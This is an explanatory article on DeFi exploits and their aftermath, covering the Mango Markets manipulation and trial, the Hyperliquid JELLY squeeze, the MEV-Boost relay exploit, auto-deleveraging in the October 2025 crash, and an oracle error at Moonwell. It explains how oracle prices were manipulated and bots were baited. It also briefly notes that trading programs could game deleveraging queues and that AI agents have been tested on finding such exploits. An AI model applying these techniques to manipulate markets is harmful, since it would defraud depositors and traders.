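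In all three cases the software ran as coded. US prosecutors brought criminal charges in the Mango Markets and Ethereum trading bot cases, and judges acquitted the defendants of wire fraud in both. The judges found that prosecutors had not proved a material false statement, but they did not rule that anything the code allows is legal.

### Mango Markets: a gain that Eisenberg owed to himself

Mango Markets was a lending and derivatives platform on the Solana blockchain. Its users could trade perpetuals, contracts that follow an asset's price and never expire. The buyer of a perpetual is "long" and gains when the price rises, while the seller is "short" and gains when it falls. Mango counted unrealized profit on these contracts as collateral, so a trader could borrow other users' deposits against a gain without closing the position.

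According to US authorities' complaints, Eisenberg put about $5 million into each of two accounts on October 11, 2022. He then used one account to sell the other more than 480 million perpetuals on MNGO, Mango's own token, at 3.8 cents each, for a position of roughly $18 million. At this point he had no overall bet on the price, because any gain in one account was a loss in the other. He then bought MNGO itself on the three exchanges that supplied prices to Mango's oracle. Few people traded the token, and his buying pushed its price above 50 cents within about half an hour.

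The scheme depended on the fact that an account can lose only what it contains. Suppose two accounts hold opposite positions of q contracts, opened at price p₀, and the short account contains M. Once the price p has risen far enough to empty the short account, the owner of both has gained

q × (p − p₀) − M

The short account had sold 480 million contracts, so its losses used up its $5 million when the price reached about 4.8 cents. At 50 cents, the long account showed a profit of more than $220 million. Mango's smart contracts counted all of that profit as collateral, even though the account that owed the money had started with only $5 million.

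Eisenberg borrowed tokens worth about $110 million against it and withdrew them. When the buying stopped, MNGO's price fell back, leaving Mango with bad debt in place of its users' deposits.

Mango's team said afterwards that the oracles had worked as they should. That is fair, since people were trading MNGO at those prices. But a price set by a few million dollars of purchases did not show what hundreds of millions of tokens would sell for. MakerDAO's one-hour price delay, which did so much harm in March 2020, would have helped, because Eisenberg would have had to hold the price up for an hour by buying from every MNGO holder who wanted to sell.

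Eisenberg soon came forward and publicly defended the trades as a legal use of the protocol. Mango's token holders voted for a settlement in which Eisenberg returned about $67 million, kept the rest and faced no criminal complaint from them. The vote did not bind the Justice Department, which brought charges on January 9, 2023, according to WilmerHale's *Reversals of Fraud Charges Highlight Difficulties in Bringing Market Manipulation Cases* (2025).

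### Hyperliquid: a losing position left with the vault

Hyperliquid is an exchange for perpetuals that runs on its own blockchain. When the deposit behind a position (its margin) gets too low, the exchange first tries to close the position on the open market. If that fails, a vault called HLP takes over the position and whatever margin remains. Members of the public fund HLP and share its profits and losses. HLP usually profits from taking over positions, because some margin is left to cover the cost of closing them.

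On March 12, 2025, a trader exposed the weakness of this arrangement by withdrawing so much margin from a very large long position in ETH that the position became open to liquidation. HLP took it over and, by Hyperliquid's account, lost about $4 million. The exchange responded by lowering the maximum leverage on bitcoin and ETH. ETH is one of the most heavily traded crypto assets, and the same move could cost far more with a token that few people trade.

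JELLY was such a token, with a market value of only about $10 million. On March 26, according to the blockchain analytics firm Arkham, one trader spread about $7.2 million over three Hyperliquid accounts. One account took a short position of $4.1 million, and the other two took long positions of $2.15 million and $1.9 million, so the positions almost cancelled out, as on Mango. Then heavy buying on other exchanges raised the price of JELLY more than fourfold. The short account ran out of margin, and because the market could not absorb a position that large, HLP took it over.

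The short position covered about 430 million tokens, sold at just under one cent each, so each one-cent rise in the price cost HLP another $4.3 million. The potential loss had no limit because the price could keep rising. Two large exchanges, Binance and OKX, announced their own JELLY perpetuals the same day, while HLP still held the position.

Hyperliquid's last resort for such losses was auto-deleveraging, which forcibly closes winning positions. It did not start in this case because the part of the HLP vault that handled liquidations could draw on the whole vault's collateral, and so still counted as solvent. Hyperliquid did use auto-deleveraging on a large scale on October 10, 2025.

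Hyperliquid's validators then voted to delist the JELLY market. They closed every position at $0.0095, near the price at which the trader had opened the short. In its announcement, Hyperliquid cited evidence of suspicious market activity and said HLP had made a profit of about $700,000 over the previous 24 hours. The foundation behind the exchange promised to compensate all users except owners of addresses it had flagged. It later paid holders of long positions as if they had sold at $0.037555. On 430 million tokens, the difference between the two prices comes to about $12 million, roughly what HLP would have lost if the positions had closed at the higher price.

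The trader may not have made any money. Arkham calculated that the trader withdrew about $6.3 million from the three accounts before Hyperliquid restricted them, leaving about $900,000 inside. If the trader never recovered that remainder, they lost almost $1 million.

### Should the validators have stepped in?

The best argument for the override is that the JELLY price no longer carried much information. Anyone willing to spend a few million dollars could move it, and each purchase took money from HLP's depositors, who had not chosen to bet against the token. Waiting for the rules to work would have rewarded the trader and encouraged others to join in. The refunds also spared ordinary traders with long positions from paying for the rescue.

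Critics objected to who made the decision and the price they chose. Gracy Chen, the head of the rival exchange Bitget, compared Hyperliquid to FTX, the exchange that collapsed in 2022. The complaint has merit, although Chen had a commercial interest in making it. Hyperliquid's own vault was losing money, and a small group of validators picked a price at which it made a profit. Traders could not have learned from any published rule that this could happen or how the validators would choose the price. The foundation also decided by itself which addresses to exclude from the refunds.

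The validators' decision to stop the market is much easier to defend than their choice of price. They could have halted trading and settled near the latest price. HLP's depositors would then have lost around $12 million, but they had accepted that risk in return for a share of liquidation profits. The foundation's refund price suggests it regarded $0.0095 as too low for honest traders.

Hyperliquid soon changed the rules that had let the loss grow. It limited how much of HLP's money could back liquidations, so that auto-deleveraging would start earlier, and capped each market's open positions based on the token's market value. It also said validators would vote on future delistings publicly, on the blockchain. These changes address the cause better than the override did, though a clear rule for setting the price in an emergency would also have been useful.

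### Trading bots that trusted the order of a block

In the third case, bots make money from other people's orders. Many exchanges on Ethereum hold a pool of two tokens and set the price so that, before fees, the product of the two amounts stays constant. A purchase therefore raises the price for the next buyer. In what traders call a sandwich, a bot that sees a large purchase waiting buys first, lets the other trader push the price up further, and then sells.

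Take a pool of $100,000 and 100,000 tokens, and a user who is about to spend $10,000.

| Step | Dollars in pool | Tokens in pool | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bot buys for $10,000 | 110,000 | 90,909 | The bot gets 9,091 tokens |
| The user buys for $10,000 | 120,000 | 83,333 | The user gets 7,576 tokens, down from 9,091 without the bot |
| The bot sells its tokens | 108,197 | 92,424 | The bot gets $11,803, a profit of $1,803 |

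The profit depends on the order of the trades. If the user's purchase disappears and somebody sells 100,000 tokens into the pool right after the bot's purchase, the bot can sell its tokens for only about $2,400. A bot therefore needs an assurance that its trades will go through in the planned order or not at all.

Ethereum itself gives no such assurance, because the validator whose turn it is to add a block may order the transactions as it likes. The assurance came from MEV-Boost, a program that most validators use. (MEV stands for maximal extractable value, the profit available from choosing and ordering transactions.) Chowdhary (2026) explains in *The 12-Second Relay Bug Behind the MIT MEV Acquittal* that MEV-Boost lets validators leave the ordering to specialized block builders. A relay passes the finished block from the builder to the validator. The validator is supposed to commit to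 the block by signing a summary of it before seeing the contents, so that it can't take advantage of them.

The Peraire-Buenos set up more than a dozen validators, according to DL News' *Court dispatch*. In April 2023, when one of these validators was due to add a block, the brothers sent out eight bait transactions that looked like profitable targets for a sandwich. Bots belonging to three traders responded by buying tokens that few other people wanted. The brothers' validator then sent the relay a commitment containing false data, and the relay released the contents of the block without checking that data. Having seen the bots' trades, the brothers replaced their own purchases with sales, leaving the bots with tokens they could not sell for anywhere near what they had paid.

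The bots risked large sums on the expected order of transactions. Chowdhary recounts an example that prosecutors presented at trial, in which a bot paid $2.3 million in a dollar-pegged token for $8.25 worth of a token called Shiba Inu. The purchase would be absurd on its own, but the bot was programmed to resell the tokens moments later in the same block. The bots' owners testified that they would not have allowed these trades had they known what would follow, but their programs could not apply that judgment once the relay had failed.

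Ethereum penalized, or "slashed," the validator for its invalid signature. The basic penalty at the time was about 1 ETH, or less than $2,000. That may discourage a validator from misbehaving over ordinary transaction fees, but it was trivial next to $25 million.

### The "code is law" defence

People who hold that "code is law" consider any action that blockchain software allows to be permissible. Eisenberg's defence was similar. DL News' *Prosecutors appeal acquittal of Mango Markets exploiter Avraham Eisenberg* quotes the description of the trades as a "successful and legal trading strategy" that exploited a flaw in Mango's design. Prosecutors called the trades ordinary fraud and market manipulation on unfamiliar technology. In 2024 a jury convicted Eisenberg of commodities fraud, commodities manipulation and wire fraud.

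Eisenberg's lawyers then filed a 77-page motion, which Blockworks' *Mango Markets crypto trader seeks acquittal or new trial* describes. They argued in part that no act in the alleged crimes had taken place in the Southern District of New York, where the trial was held. On May 23, 2025, Judge Arun Subramanian found the link between the trading and New York too weak and vacated the two commodities convictions. Venable's *Venue Fatal in Crypto Fraud Case* (2025) points out that courts rarely overturn a jury's verdict in this way, especially over the place of trial. Prosecutors were left to decide whether to pursue those two charges again, as Bloomberg Law's *Crypto Trader’s Convictions Vacated in Mango Markets Fraud Case* (2025) noted.

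Subramanian went further on wire fraud and acquitted Eisenberg. Wire fraud requires a false statement, and the prosecution's best argument was that Eisenberg made one by pressing "borrow" without meaning to repay. The judge found no evidence that Mango required users to promise repayment. The platform had no terms of service, and the button could just as well have been labeled "access collateral". Prosecutors also argued that by borrowing, Eisenberg had implied that the collateral was valuable. Subramanian replied that the platform had calculated the collateral's value itself, so Eisenberg had not misrepresented it.

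Prosecutors appealed and disputed this reasoning in a brief of December 22, 2025. They argued that to borrow plainly means to take something with the intent to repay it, and that Mango's user guide told borrowers they had to pay interest and keep their "Health Ratio" above 0% until they had repaid the loan. They also argued that fraud does not require a written contract, and that courts regularly uphold convictions for broken promises that no contract contained. They saw nothing special about Mango's code, since banks also use software to approve loans, and people at Mango could change or pause the platform, as they did after Eisenberg's trades.

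The user guide seems to be the prosecutors' strongest evidence, because it shows that borrowers had obligations and that Mango had published them. Their point about the pause is also good. If people can stop the code whenever they dislike the result, it is hard to argue that users agreed to be bound by the code alone. But neither point addresses Subramanian's remark about the collateral. The oracle price was a real market price, and the problem was that Eisenberg had produced it. That is an accusation of manipulation, which the commodities charges covered, but Subramanian vacated those charges because of where the trial took place.

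According to the law firm WilmerHale, prosecutors find it difficult to charge manipulation that consists only of trading, with no false statement, so they have looked for implied misrepresentations instead. The firm counts the Eisenberg ruling among three recent decisions that show the limits of this approach.

### The case against the Peraire-Buenos

Prosecutors indicted the brothers in May 2024, and in July 2025 Judge Jessica Clarke let the case go to trial. Bloomberg Law's *MIT Grad Brothers Fraud Jury Unable to Reach a Verdict* (2025) reported that jurors could not agree after a highly technical three-week trial and three days of deliberation. Clarke declared a mistrial on November 7, 2025. Days later, prosecutors asked for a new trial as early as February, according to Bloomberg Law's *MIT Crypto Brothers Should Face New Trial Next Year, US Says* (2025). The brothers asked Clarke to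 acquit them instead.

At a hearing in early 2026, a lawyer for James Peraire-Bueno relied on the Eisenberg ruling. The lawyer said that Ethereum and MEV-Boost had no terms of service either, and that a bait transaction contained no promise about the order of a block. Clarke asked whether the slashing penalty might work as a rule. The lawyer called it just a "disincentive". A fine can be read as a prohibition or a price, and a penalty of about 1 ETH looks more like a price, at least to somebody expecting to make millions.

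The prosecutor, Danielle Kudla, considered the lack of terms irrelevant because almost every step was a trick aimed at these particular bots. She also saw a difference from Mango. According to its specifications, MEV-Boost was meant to prevent validators from modifying blocks, so there was written evidence of what the designers intended. Its creator, Flashbots, confirmed that intent by releasing a fix within 24 hours.

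Industry groups worried about letting prosecutors enforce such intentions. Coin Center's *Amicus Brief in Support of Peraire-Bueno’s Objections to “Honest Validator” Theory* opposed basing fraud on how an honest validator is supposed to behave. The group told the court that a conviction would impose a "novel and alien code of conduct" on validators and scare people away from running them. Coin Center campaigns for the industry, but validators had reason to be concerned, because many of them profit from reordering transactions, as did the victims in this case.

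Clarke acquitted the brothers of all charges, including money laundering, on November 16, 2026. The false data in the commitment could not support a fraud conviction because the relay never looked at it. In a passage Chowdhary quotes, the data "had no effect on the behavior of its recipient". Clarke accepted that the scheme may have frustrated the "spirit" of MEV-Boost but did not consider that enough for fraud, and described Ethereum as an adversarial environment without terms of use. The Jerusalem Post's *US judge acquits MIT-educated brothers in $25 million cryptocurrency heist case* reported that the bait transactions contained no misrepresentations and that the brothers had not placed them on a regulated market with rules against such conduct.

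Under this reasoning, the false data was immaterial because the relay did not check it, so nobody was deceived. If the relay had checked, it would have rejected the commitment and the scheme would have failed. Fraud law may therefore give an operator less protection than one might expect when its software skips a check, even though that is when the operator most needs it.

Only one of the two acquittals is final. In *United States v. Martin Linen Supply* (1977), the Supreme Court held that prosecutors cannot appeal when a judge acquits after a jury has failed to agree. The Peraire-Bueno case is therefore over, and Clarke told the clerk to close it. Eisenberg's jury did reach a verdict, so an appeals court that disagrees with Subramanian can restore the wire fraud conviction. Eisenberg has meanwhile been serving a four-year sentence for possessing child sexual abuse material, which investigators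 found when he was arrested over Mango.

Neither judge adopted "code is law" as a principle. Clarke wrote that the court was not deciding whether the brothers' conduct was right, or even whether it broke laws that prosecutors had not invoked. Both judges gave weight to the lack of terms of use, so a protocol that publishes clear terms and makes users accept them might fare better in court. But terms would do little against an anonymous trader nobody can find, and they would not bring the money back quickly.

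### Where intention and code parted

| System | What its designers wanted | What the software required | What nobody had made it check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mango Markets | Loans backed by collateral that could repay them | Enough collateral at the oracle's current price | Whether anyone could pay the trader's profit or buy the tokens at that price |
| Hyperliquid | A vault that closes failed positions at a modest cost | The vault takes over what the market cannot absorb | Whether the position was too large for the token's market |
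| MEV-Boost relay | Validators that commit to a block before seeing it | A signed commitment before the relay releases the block | Whether the commitment was valid |

The relay had an ordinary programming error, which Flashbots fixed in a day. Its designers had written down what the relay should prevent, so a reviewer could have found the missing check by comparing the code with that document.

Mango and Hyperliquid had a harder problem, because their code matched their published rules. A reviewer looking for bugs could have approved both systems. To find the weakness, somebody had to ask what a trader with several accounts and a few million dollars could do to the price of a thinly traded token, and who would pay if one of the accounts ran out of money. Traders had a strong incentive to ask, and researchers have since tested whether AI agents can find and exploit such weaknesses. Hyperliquid's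 later limits on position size address the problem directly, but somebody has to set a limit for each token and revise it as the market changes.

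## October 10, 2025: a liquidation cascade that closed winning positions

On October 10, 2025, crypto prices fell so fast that derivatives exchanges could not sell losing positions for enough to cover their losses. Several exchanges, including Binance and Hyperliquid, made up the difference through auto-deleveraging (ADL), which closes winning traders' positions. A fixed rule decided which winning positions to close, whereas in the JELLY case in March, Hyperliquid's validators had voted to close the market. ADL trades affected more than 19,000 accounts on Hyperliquid alone.

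*Autodeleveraging* (Chitra, 2026) traces ADL to the exchange Huobi in 2015 and the usual ranking formula to the exchange BitMEX in 2016. Exchanges that rank accounts this way handle well over 95% of trading in perpetuals, yet formal analysis of ADL seems to have begun only after the October 2025 crash.

### How a loss reaches a winner's account

A perpetual lets a trader hold a position much larger than the margin behind it. Crypto exchanges allow positions of up to 125 times the margin, compared with about 10 to 15 times for stock index futures on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange. Longs and shorts make regular payments to each other, called funding, which keep the contract's price close to the asset's. Every long has a short of equal size, so the exchange can pay winners in full only if it collects from losers.

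Suppose a trader deposits $1,000 and buys 100 contracts at $100 each, a position of $10,000 at 10 times leverage. The deposit is gone if the price falls to $90. The exchange has three defences, which it uses in order:

1. It starts selling the position on its order book at $91, when $100 of the deposit is left. Any sale above $90 keeps the loss inside the trader's account.
2. If the best it can get is $88, the loss is $1,200 and $200 is missing. Binance and similar companies then draw on an insurance fund that they fill from fees. On Hyperliquid, the HLP vault takes over the position. One estimate for mid-2025 put the funds of the exchanges OKX and Bybit at roughly $300 million and $150 million.
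3. If the reserve cannot bear the loss, the exchange closes the failed long against somebody's winning short at $90, the price at which the losing account reaches zero. The owner of the short keeps the deposit and the profit down to $90, but misses the $200 that a price of $88 would have brought, along with anything the short would have gained or lost later.

Binance, Bybit and OKX are ordinary companies that hold their customers' deposits. Hyperliquid, Lighter, Drift and Paradex run on blockchains, although Chitra describes Hyperliquid as a hybrid because a small group controls its oracles and markets. Outsiders can reconstruct what Hyperliquid did to each account, but Binance does not publish the data needed to do this. Nearly all the detailed evidence about ADL that day therefore comes from Hyperliquid, which is much smaller than Binance.

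### Forty minutes

Amberdata, a crypto data firm, reconstructed the crash using data from nine exchanges. Campbell, Hey and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Based Auto-Deleveraging*, timed the waves of ADL on Hyperliquid.

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 13:40 | Open derivatives positions peak at $146.7 billion |
| 14:57 | The Trump administration announces tariffs |
| 20:50 | The 40-minute cascade begins |
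| 21:15 | Exchanges liquidate $3.2 billion of positions in one minute |
| 21:16:05 | Hyperliquid's first large wave of ADL begins and closes $177 million of positions |
| 21:17:06 | A larger wave begins and closes $387 million |
| 21:27 | Buy orders within 0.5% of bitcoin's price shrink to $170,000 |
| 21:30 | The cascade ends |
| 01:50 on October 11 | Open positions reach a low of $110.0 billion |

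The sales failed because almost no buy orders were left near the market price by 21:27. That afternoon, buyers on seven exchanges had been offering to take about $54 million of bitcoin perpetuals within 0.5% of the market price. By 21:27, 99.7% of those orders had been withdrawn or filled. A forced sale that would barely have moved the price earlier in the day could now push it through the liquidation levels of many other accounts. Longs made up 84% of the liquidated positions, so most of the forced trades were sales. This was the same price spiral seen in lending, but with higher leverage and less time. Researchers have since simulated such synchronized selling with AI agents.

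Published totals for the day differ by a factor of two. FTI Consulting's *The Crypto Crash of October 2025* (2025) gives the usual figure of more than $19 billion in roughly a day but cites no source. Amberdata counts $9.89 billion between 13:00 and 03:00, of which $6.93 billion, or 70%, fell within the 40 minutes. The difference in time period explains only part of the gap. After the cascade, liquidations ran at about $0.37 billion an hour, so another ten hours at that pace would add less than $4 billion. The rest must come from exchanges that Amberdata left out or from different ways of counting.

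Both totals measure the size of the positions, which is much larger than the amount their owners lost. At 10 times leverage, $1.9 billion of margin supports $19 billion of positions.

### A dollar token at 65 cents

Some accounts liquidated on Binance might have survived on another exchange. USDe is a token that aims to stay at $1 by holding positions whose gains and losses offset each other. During the worst of the selling, it traded in the mid-$0.60s on Binance, according to FTI Consulting, but stayed much closer to $1 on other exchanges and in several DeFi pools.

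Many leveraged products priced collateral from the exchange's own market. A trader might, for example, deposit 100,000 USDe to back a bitcoin position that needs at least $70,000 of margin. If USDe falls to $0.65 on the exchange, the deposit counts as $65,000 and the exchange liquidates the position, even if bitcoin has not moved and USDe still sells for almost a dollar elsewhere. FTI Consulting says the markdown pushed thousands of accounts below their margin requirements. The claim is plausible, but nobody outside Binance can check the number.

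Shared margin spread such losses from one asset to another. Many exchanges let all of a trader's holdings support all of the trader's positions, so a profit on one can cover a loss on another. This saves money in calm markets. In a crash, losses on the weakest asset can lead the exchange to liquidate the rest of the account, including sound holdings, and those sales lower prices for other traders too.

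FTI Consulting recommends taking prices from several exchanges, giving more weight to those with more trading and discarding outliers. That would probably have prevented the USDe liquidations, because the price was badly wrong on only one market. It protects less well against manipulation, because a trader can move prices on several exchanges at once, as Eisenberg did when he bought on all three exchanges that Mango's oracle used.

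### Which winner goes first

Campbell and colleagues describe the standard ranking as percentage profit multiplied by leverage. The exchange closes the account with the highest score, then the next, until it has closed enough. Chitra writes the scores slightly differently, as leverage multiplied by a ratio of prices. Hyperliquid divides the current price by the trader's entry price, and Binance divides it by the price at which the account would reach zero.

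These details can change whose position is closed. The example below uses long positions after a rise to $120, because the formulas are easiest to follow in that direction, and measures each trader's leverage at entry.

| | Account A | Account B | Account C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry price | $100 | $50 | $100 |
| Leverage | 10 | 2 | 5 |
| Price at which the account reaches zero | $90 | $25 | $80 |
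| Percentage profit × leverage | 2.0 | 2.8 | 1.0 |
| Hyperliquid's score, as Chitra gives it | 12.0 | 4.8 | 6.0 |
| Binance's score, as Chitra gives it | 13.3 | 9.6 | 7.5 |

Account B belongs to a cautious trader who bought early. It is first in the queue under the BitMEX formula, second under Binance's score and last under Hyperliquid's. B is the safest of the three accounts and moves up the queue mainly because it has made the most money, yet exchanges defend such rankings as a measure of risk.

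Traders can also game the queue. Campbell and colleagues point out that the owner of B could sell to another account of their own at $120 and immediately buy back at the same price. This would turn the profit into margin and reset the entry price, so the percentage profit would drop to zero while the position and its risk stayed the same. This is specification exploitation, and any trading program that models the ranking formula could work it out.

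Splitting an account may help too. Chitra finds that Hyperliquid's formula resists proportional splits, because each part has the same leverage as the whole. Campbell and colleagues show that an uneven split can still work against a BitMEX-type queue, with one risky part at the front and a safer part behind other people's accounts.

### Half a hedge

A winning short is often one half of a hedge. Suppose a fund owns 50 ETH at $4,000 each and has shorted 50 ETH of perpetuals to protect itself. If the price falls to $3,600, the fund loses $20,000 on the coins and gains $20,000 on the short. If the exchange then closes the short and ETH falls to $3,200, the fund loses another $20,000 with nothing to offset it. FTI Consulting reports that on October 10, exchanges reduced or closed the shorts of some of the best-hedged traders.

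To replace the hedge, a trader has to sell new perpetuals into the same empty order book. With shared margin, gains on the short may also have been supporting the trader's other positions. Once the short is closed, a further fall in prices can push those into liquidation too.

ADL can change a position without an order from its owner, which is easy to overlook when delegating trading to software. A bot that worked out its holdings from its own past orders would carry on as if the hedge were still there. It would need to read its actual position from the exchange and have instructions for what to do when ADL closes one side of a hedge.

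### Did Hyperliquid take too much?

Chitra, who works at the risk firm Gauntlet, estimates that Hyperliquid took $45.0 million to $51.7 million more from winners than it needed to. The data cover the 12 minutes from 21:16 to 21:27 and about $2.1 billion of liquidations in some 160 assets. Chitra groups the forced trades into 16 waves and replays the recorded prices twice for each, once with auto-deleveraging (ADL) and once without. The winners' accounts are worth about $60.1 million less with ADL. Chitra estimates how much of that was necessary by multiplying the size of each forced trade by the gap between the exchange's reference price and the trade's price. The total is $15.1 million, which leaves an excess of $45.0 million. Valuing the winners' lost positions up to five seconds later raises the estimate to $51.7 million.

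Whether Hyperliquid took too much from winners depends heavily on the $15.1 million benchmark. By Chitra's own calculation, the losing accounts were about $100.1 million below zero in total, and by that measure Hyperliquid took too little. The narrower benchmark may be the right one for judging individual forced trades, but "unnecessary" is a strong word for a loss that exists under only one of the two definitions.

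Five seconds is also a short time for judging a closed position. Campbell and colleagues cite a study of the same event by Jia and colleagues, which found that the forced closures benefited many short sellers by buying back their positions near the bottom of the market. Results varied between accounts because there were several waves and a trader's place in the queue mattered. A trader betting on lower prices may therefore have come out ahead, while one who needed the short as a hedge still had hours of unwanted risk.

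In an earlier version of the paper, Chitra assumed that ADL could take a winner's deposit as well as the profit. Chitra corrected the model after critics objected that exchanges return the deposit when they close a position. The paper still includes a figure of $653.6 million, but it describes an idealized queue that draws on whole accounts, not actual losses. Chitra also suggests that Binance overused ADL far more than Hyperliquid did, but without account data from Binance, this is little more than a guess.

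Nagu Thogiti, one of the critics, then wrote a follow-up with Chitra and two others, *Autodeleveraging as Online Learning* (Chitra, Thogiti and colleagues, 2026). It reports the same range of $45.0 million to $51.7 million, but it uses the same data and mostly the same method, so it doesn't independently confirm that range.

Customers' later behavior provides weaker evidence. By November 30, 2025, the value of open positions on Hyperliquid was down by nearly half, while the value on Binance and Lighter had recovered to earlier levels. Some commentators blamed aggressive ADL, but traders may have left for other reasons, and Binance had also used ADL.

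### An impossibility result and its fairness measure

Chitra also proves that no fixed ADL rule can achieve three goals at once as an exchange grows: keeping uncovered losses rare, protecting the biggest winner and preserving the exchange's revenue. The proof compares two rates of growth. With n traders, the losers' combined shortfall grows roughly in proportion to n. The largest single profit grows more slowly, for example with the square root of n if large profits follow a power law with exponent 2. Chitra measures fairness by this ratio:

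largest profit remaining after ADL ÷ losses covered by ADL

As n grows, the denominator grows faster than the numerator, so the ratio falls towards zero. An exchange can prevent this by covering a smaller and smaller share of the shortfall through ADL, but then it has to leave losses uncovered or pay them from an insurance fund, which reduces its revenue.

The result is less bleak than it sounds, because the ratio can collapse without any winner being treated worse. Suppose losses beyond the margin average $100 per trader, profits average $200 per trader, and the exchange covers the shortfall by taking the same percentage from each winner. That percentage is 50%, however many traders there are. With 10,000 traders, the shortfall is $1 million, and a top winner with $100,000 of profit keeps $50,000, so the ratio of remaining profit to shortfall is 5%. With a million traders, the shortfall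 is $100 million, and a top winner with $1 million of profit keeps $500,000. The ratio falls to 0.5%, though the top winner still loses half. The theorem rules out a largest profit that keeps pace with the exchange's total losses, but few traders would define fairness that way.

The theorem also assumes that shortfalls exceed what the exchange can sustainably set aside from fees. To check this, Chitra compares the $100.1 million shortfall with the fees Hyperliquid could have diverted during the same minutes, at most about $250,000. But insurance funds build up over months of calm trading, so this comparison is weak evidence of whether a fund could have covered the loss. Where fees can keep up with shortfalls, the theorem does not apply, and it may be possible to meet all three goals.

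In Chitra's model of repeated ADL, the strategy that restores solvency in the fewest rounds also costs the exchange the most future revenue, because it falls most heavily on the biggest winners, who tend to pay the most fees.

### Equal percentages

Chitra prefers an alternative, the equal-percentage rule, on grounds of fairness, and Drift and Paradex use some form of it. Suppose three winners have profits of $8,000, $4,000 and $500, and the exchange needs $7,500. If it uses a queue that starts with the second account, it takes all $4,000 from that account, $3,500 from the first and nothing from the third. Under the equal-percentage rule, it takes 60% of each winner's profit, or $4,800, $2,400 and $300.

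Chitra shows that, under mild assumptions, only this rule meets three conditions. A trader with a larger profit than another before ADL must still have the larger profit afterwards, splitting an account must not change the total taken from its owner, and multiplying every amount by the same number must not change the percentages. A queue easily fails the first condition, since it can wipe out one winner and spare an almost identical one.

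Chitra and colleagues tested this rule on the 16 waves, along with an algorithm called mirror descent, which adjusts its choices from one wave to the next. They penalized each rule for taking too much or too little, and separately for concentrating the burden on a few accounts.

| Rule | Wrong amount | Concentrated burden | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperliquid's queue | $53.8 million | $11.1 million | $64.9 million |
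| Equal percentages, in whole contracts | $3.0 million | $0.4 million | $3.4 million |
| Mirror descent | $1.8 million | $2.6 million | $4.4 million |

Chitra and colleagues acknowledge that the queue's penalty depends mainly on how much an exchange sets out to collect, while the choice between a queue and equal percentages mainly affects who pays. Replacing the queue would therefore not save $45 million by itself. Hyperliquid would also have to aim for a smaller total, and the right total depends on sale prices that nobody knows until the sales are over.

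The test also assumes that prices would have moved the same way under a different rule. Traders who expected that rule might have withdrawn money, placed other orders or taken more risk, which would have changed how the crash unfolded. The case for sharing the burden more widely is still fairly strong because it doesn't require forecasting prices.

### Highest leverage first

Campbell and colleagues ask a different question. Given that the exchange must close a certain quantity of positions, which closures leave it least exposed to the next price move? For accounts that hold a single asset, the answer is to cut the most leveraged account until it is level with the next, then cut both together, and so on. An account's leverage after the cut is

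price × remaining contracts ÷ account value

A short position with 10x leverage loses all its collateral if the price rises by 10%, while one with 5x leverage loses it all at 20%.

| Account | Position before | Account value | Leverage before | Amount closed | Leverage after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | $100,000 | $10,000 | 10 | $50,000 | 5 |
| E | $60,000 | $10,000 | 6 | $10,000 | 5 |
| F | $40,000 | $20,000 | 2 | $0 | 2 |

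Here the exchange has to close $60,000. A queue with D at the front would take the whole amount from D and leave E at 6. The leverage rule also resists the tricks that work on queues. Selling to oneself changes neither the position nor the account value, and splitting an account leaves at least one part with leverage as high as the original's.

Accounts with several assets are harder to handle, because a position that looks risky alone may be hedging another. Campbell and colleagues therefore measure each account's exposure to the common movement of all prices and reduce the most exposed accounts first. When they applied this version to Hyperliquid's first large wave, it achieved 90% of the possible reduction in risk, compared with 32.5% for Hyperliquid's actual closures. Hyperliquid tended to close accounts completely, with little regard to leverage. Campbell and colleagues' version took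 less than four seconds to compute, while finding the best possible allocation took about 32 hours.

The gap looks smaller in dollars. The simulated future loss was $538.3 million under Hyperliquid's allocation and $531.2 million under the best one, a difference of about 1%. Even the best choice of winning positions to close would have left most of the exchange's risk in place.

Another objection is that winners have just made money, so they are the accounts least likely to fail next. Campbell and colleagues accept that this has some force for accounts with one asset, but less for mixed portfolios, where a gain on one position can accompany a dangerous loss on another. Their rule protects the exchange and is not designed to be fair to traders, so it is only a partial alternative to equal percentages. An exchange would first have to decide whether its own protection or fairness to traders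 matters more.

### Why lending protocols do not close healthy loans

Lending protocols such as Aave have no equivalent of ADL. Chitra attributes the difference to solvency requirements. A lender requires every loan to have enough collateral of its own, while a derivatives exchange needs only enough money in total. This lets the exchange offer far more leverage, but it can make solvent traders pay for insolvent ones. On Aave, a borrower with a health factor above 1 keeps the loan no matter how many other loans fail. If liquidation does not recover a debt, the protocol and its lenders bear the loss.

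Loans also leave liquidators more room. In the earlier worked example, bots could liquidate the loan once ETH had fallen to $1,750, and the collateral was worth more than the debt until ETH reached $1,400, a further fall of 20%. For the perpetual with 10 times leverage, the room was only about 1%, from $91 to $90. Amberdata puts the largest fall in ETH on October 10 at 20.1%. If a loan with the same 80% threshold had been exactly at its limit before the crash and no bot had liquidated it, its collateral would have been worth almost exactly its debt at the lowest point. Loans against smaller tokens were in more danger, since LINK and UNI fell by 61% and 70% at their lowest. These loans depended on stricter thresholds and on bots that sold the collateral early enough.

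This room limits leverage. With a threshold of 80%, someone who keeps borrowing to buy more collateral can build a position of at most five times their own money. The room also doesn't protect against a bad price. A lender that accepted USDe and took its price from Binance would have liquidated sound loans, while one that used prices from the DeFi pools where USDe held up would have had little reason to liquidate them.

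## Moonwell and the rsETH crisis: emergency powers slower than the bots

A wrong price can make healthy loans look unsafe or worthless collateral look valuable. Moonwell, a lending protocol on the blockchains Base and Optimism, had both problems within four months. In November 2025 its oracle valued one token at billions of dollars, and a borrower exploited the error within about 30 seconds. In February 2026 it valued another token at $1.12 instead of about $2,200, and bots started seizing collateral in the same block. Moonwell's risk manager reacted in four minutes but had no power to correct the price.

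In Aave's April 2026 crisis, an attacker used stolen tokens as collateral to borrow about $193 million, and depositors then emptied the lending pool. Aave froze that pool about seven hours later. The crisis did not involve a faulty price feed.

### A token priced at $5.8 billion

Many ETH holders stake their coins, which means locking them up to help run Ethereum and earn rewards. Kelp DAO, a staking service, issues rsETH as a receipt for staked ETH, and wrsETH is a wrapped version of that token. On November 4, 2025, one wrsETH should have been worth 1.057 ETH, but at 05:45 UTC Moonwell's Chainlink oracle reported its price as about 1.65 million ETH, or $5.8 billion. A hack of the exchange Balancer had drained many trading pools the day before. According to an unconfirmed explanation in an analysis posted on OKX, the oracle may have been reading prices from depleted pools.

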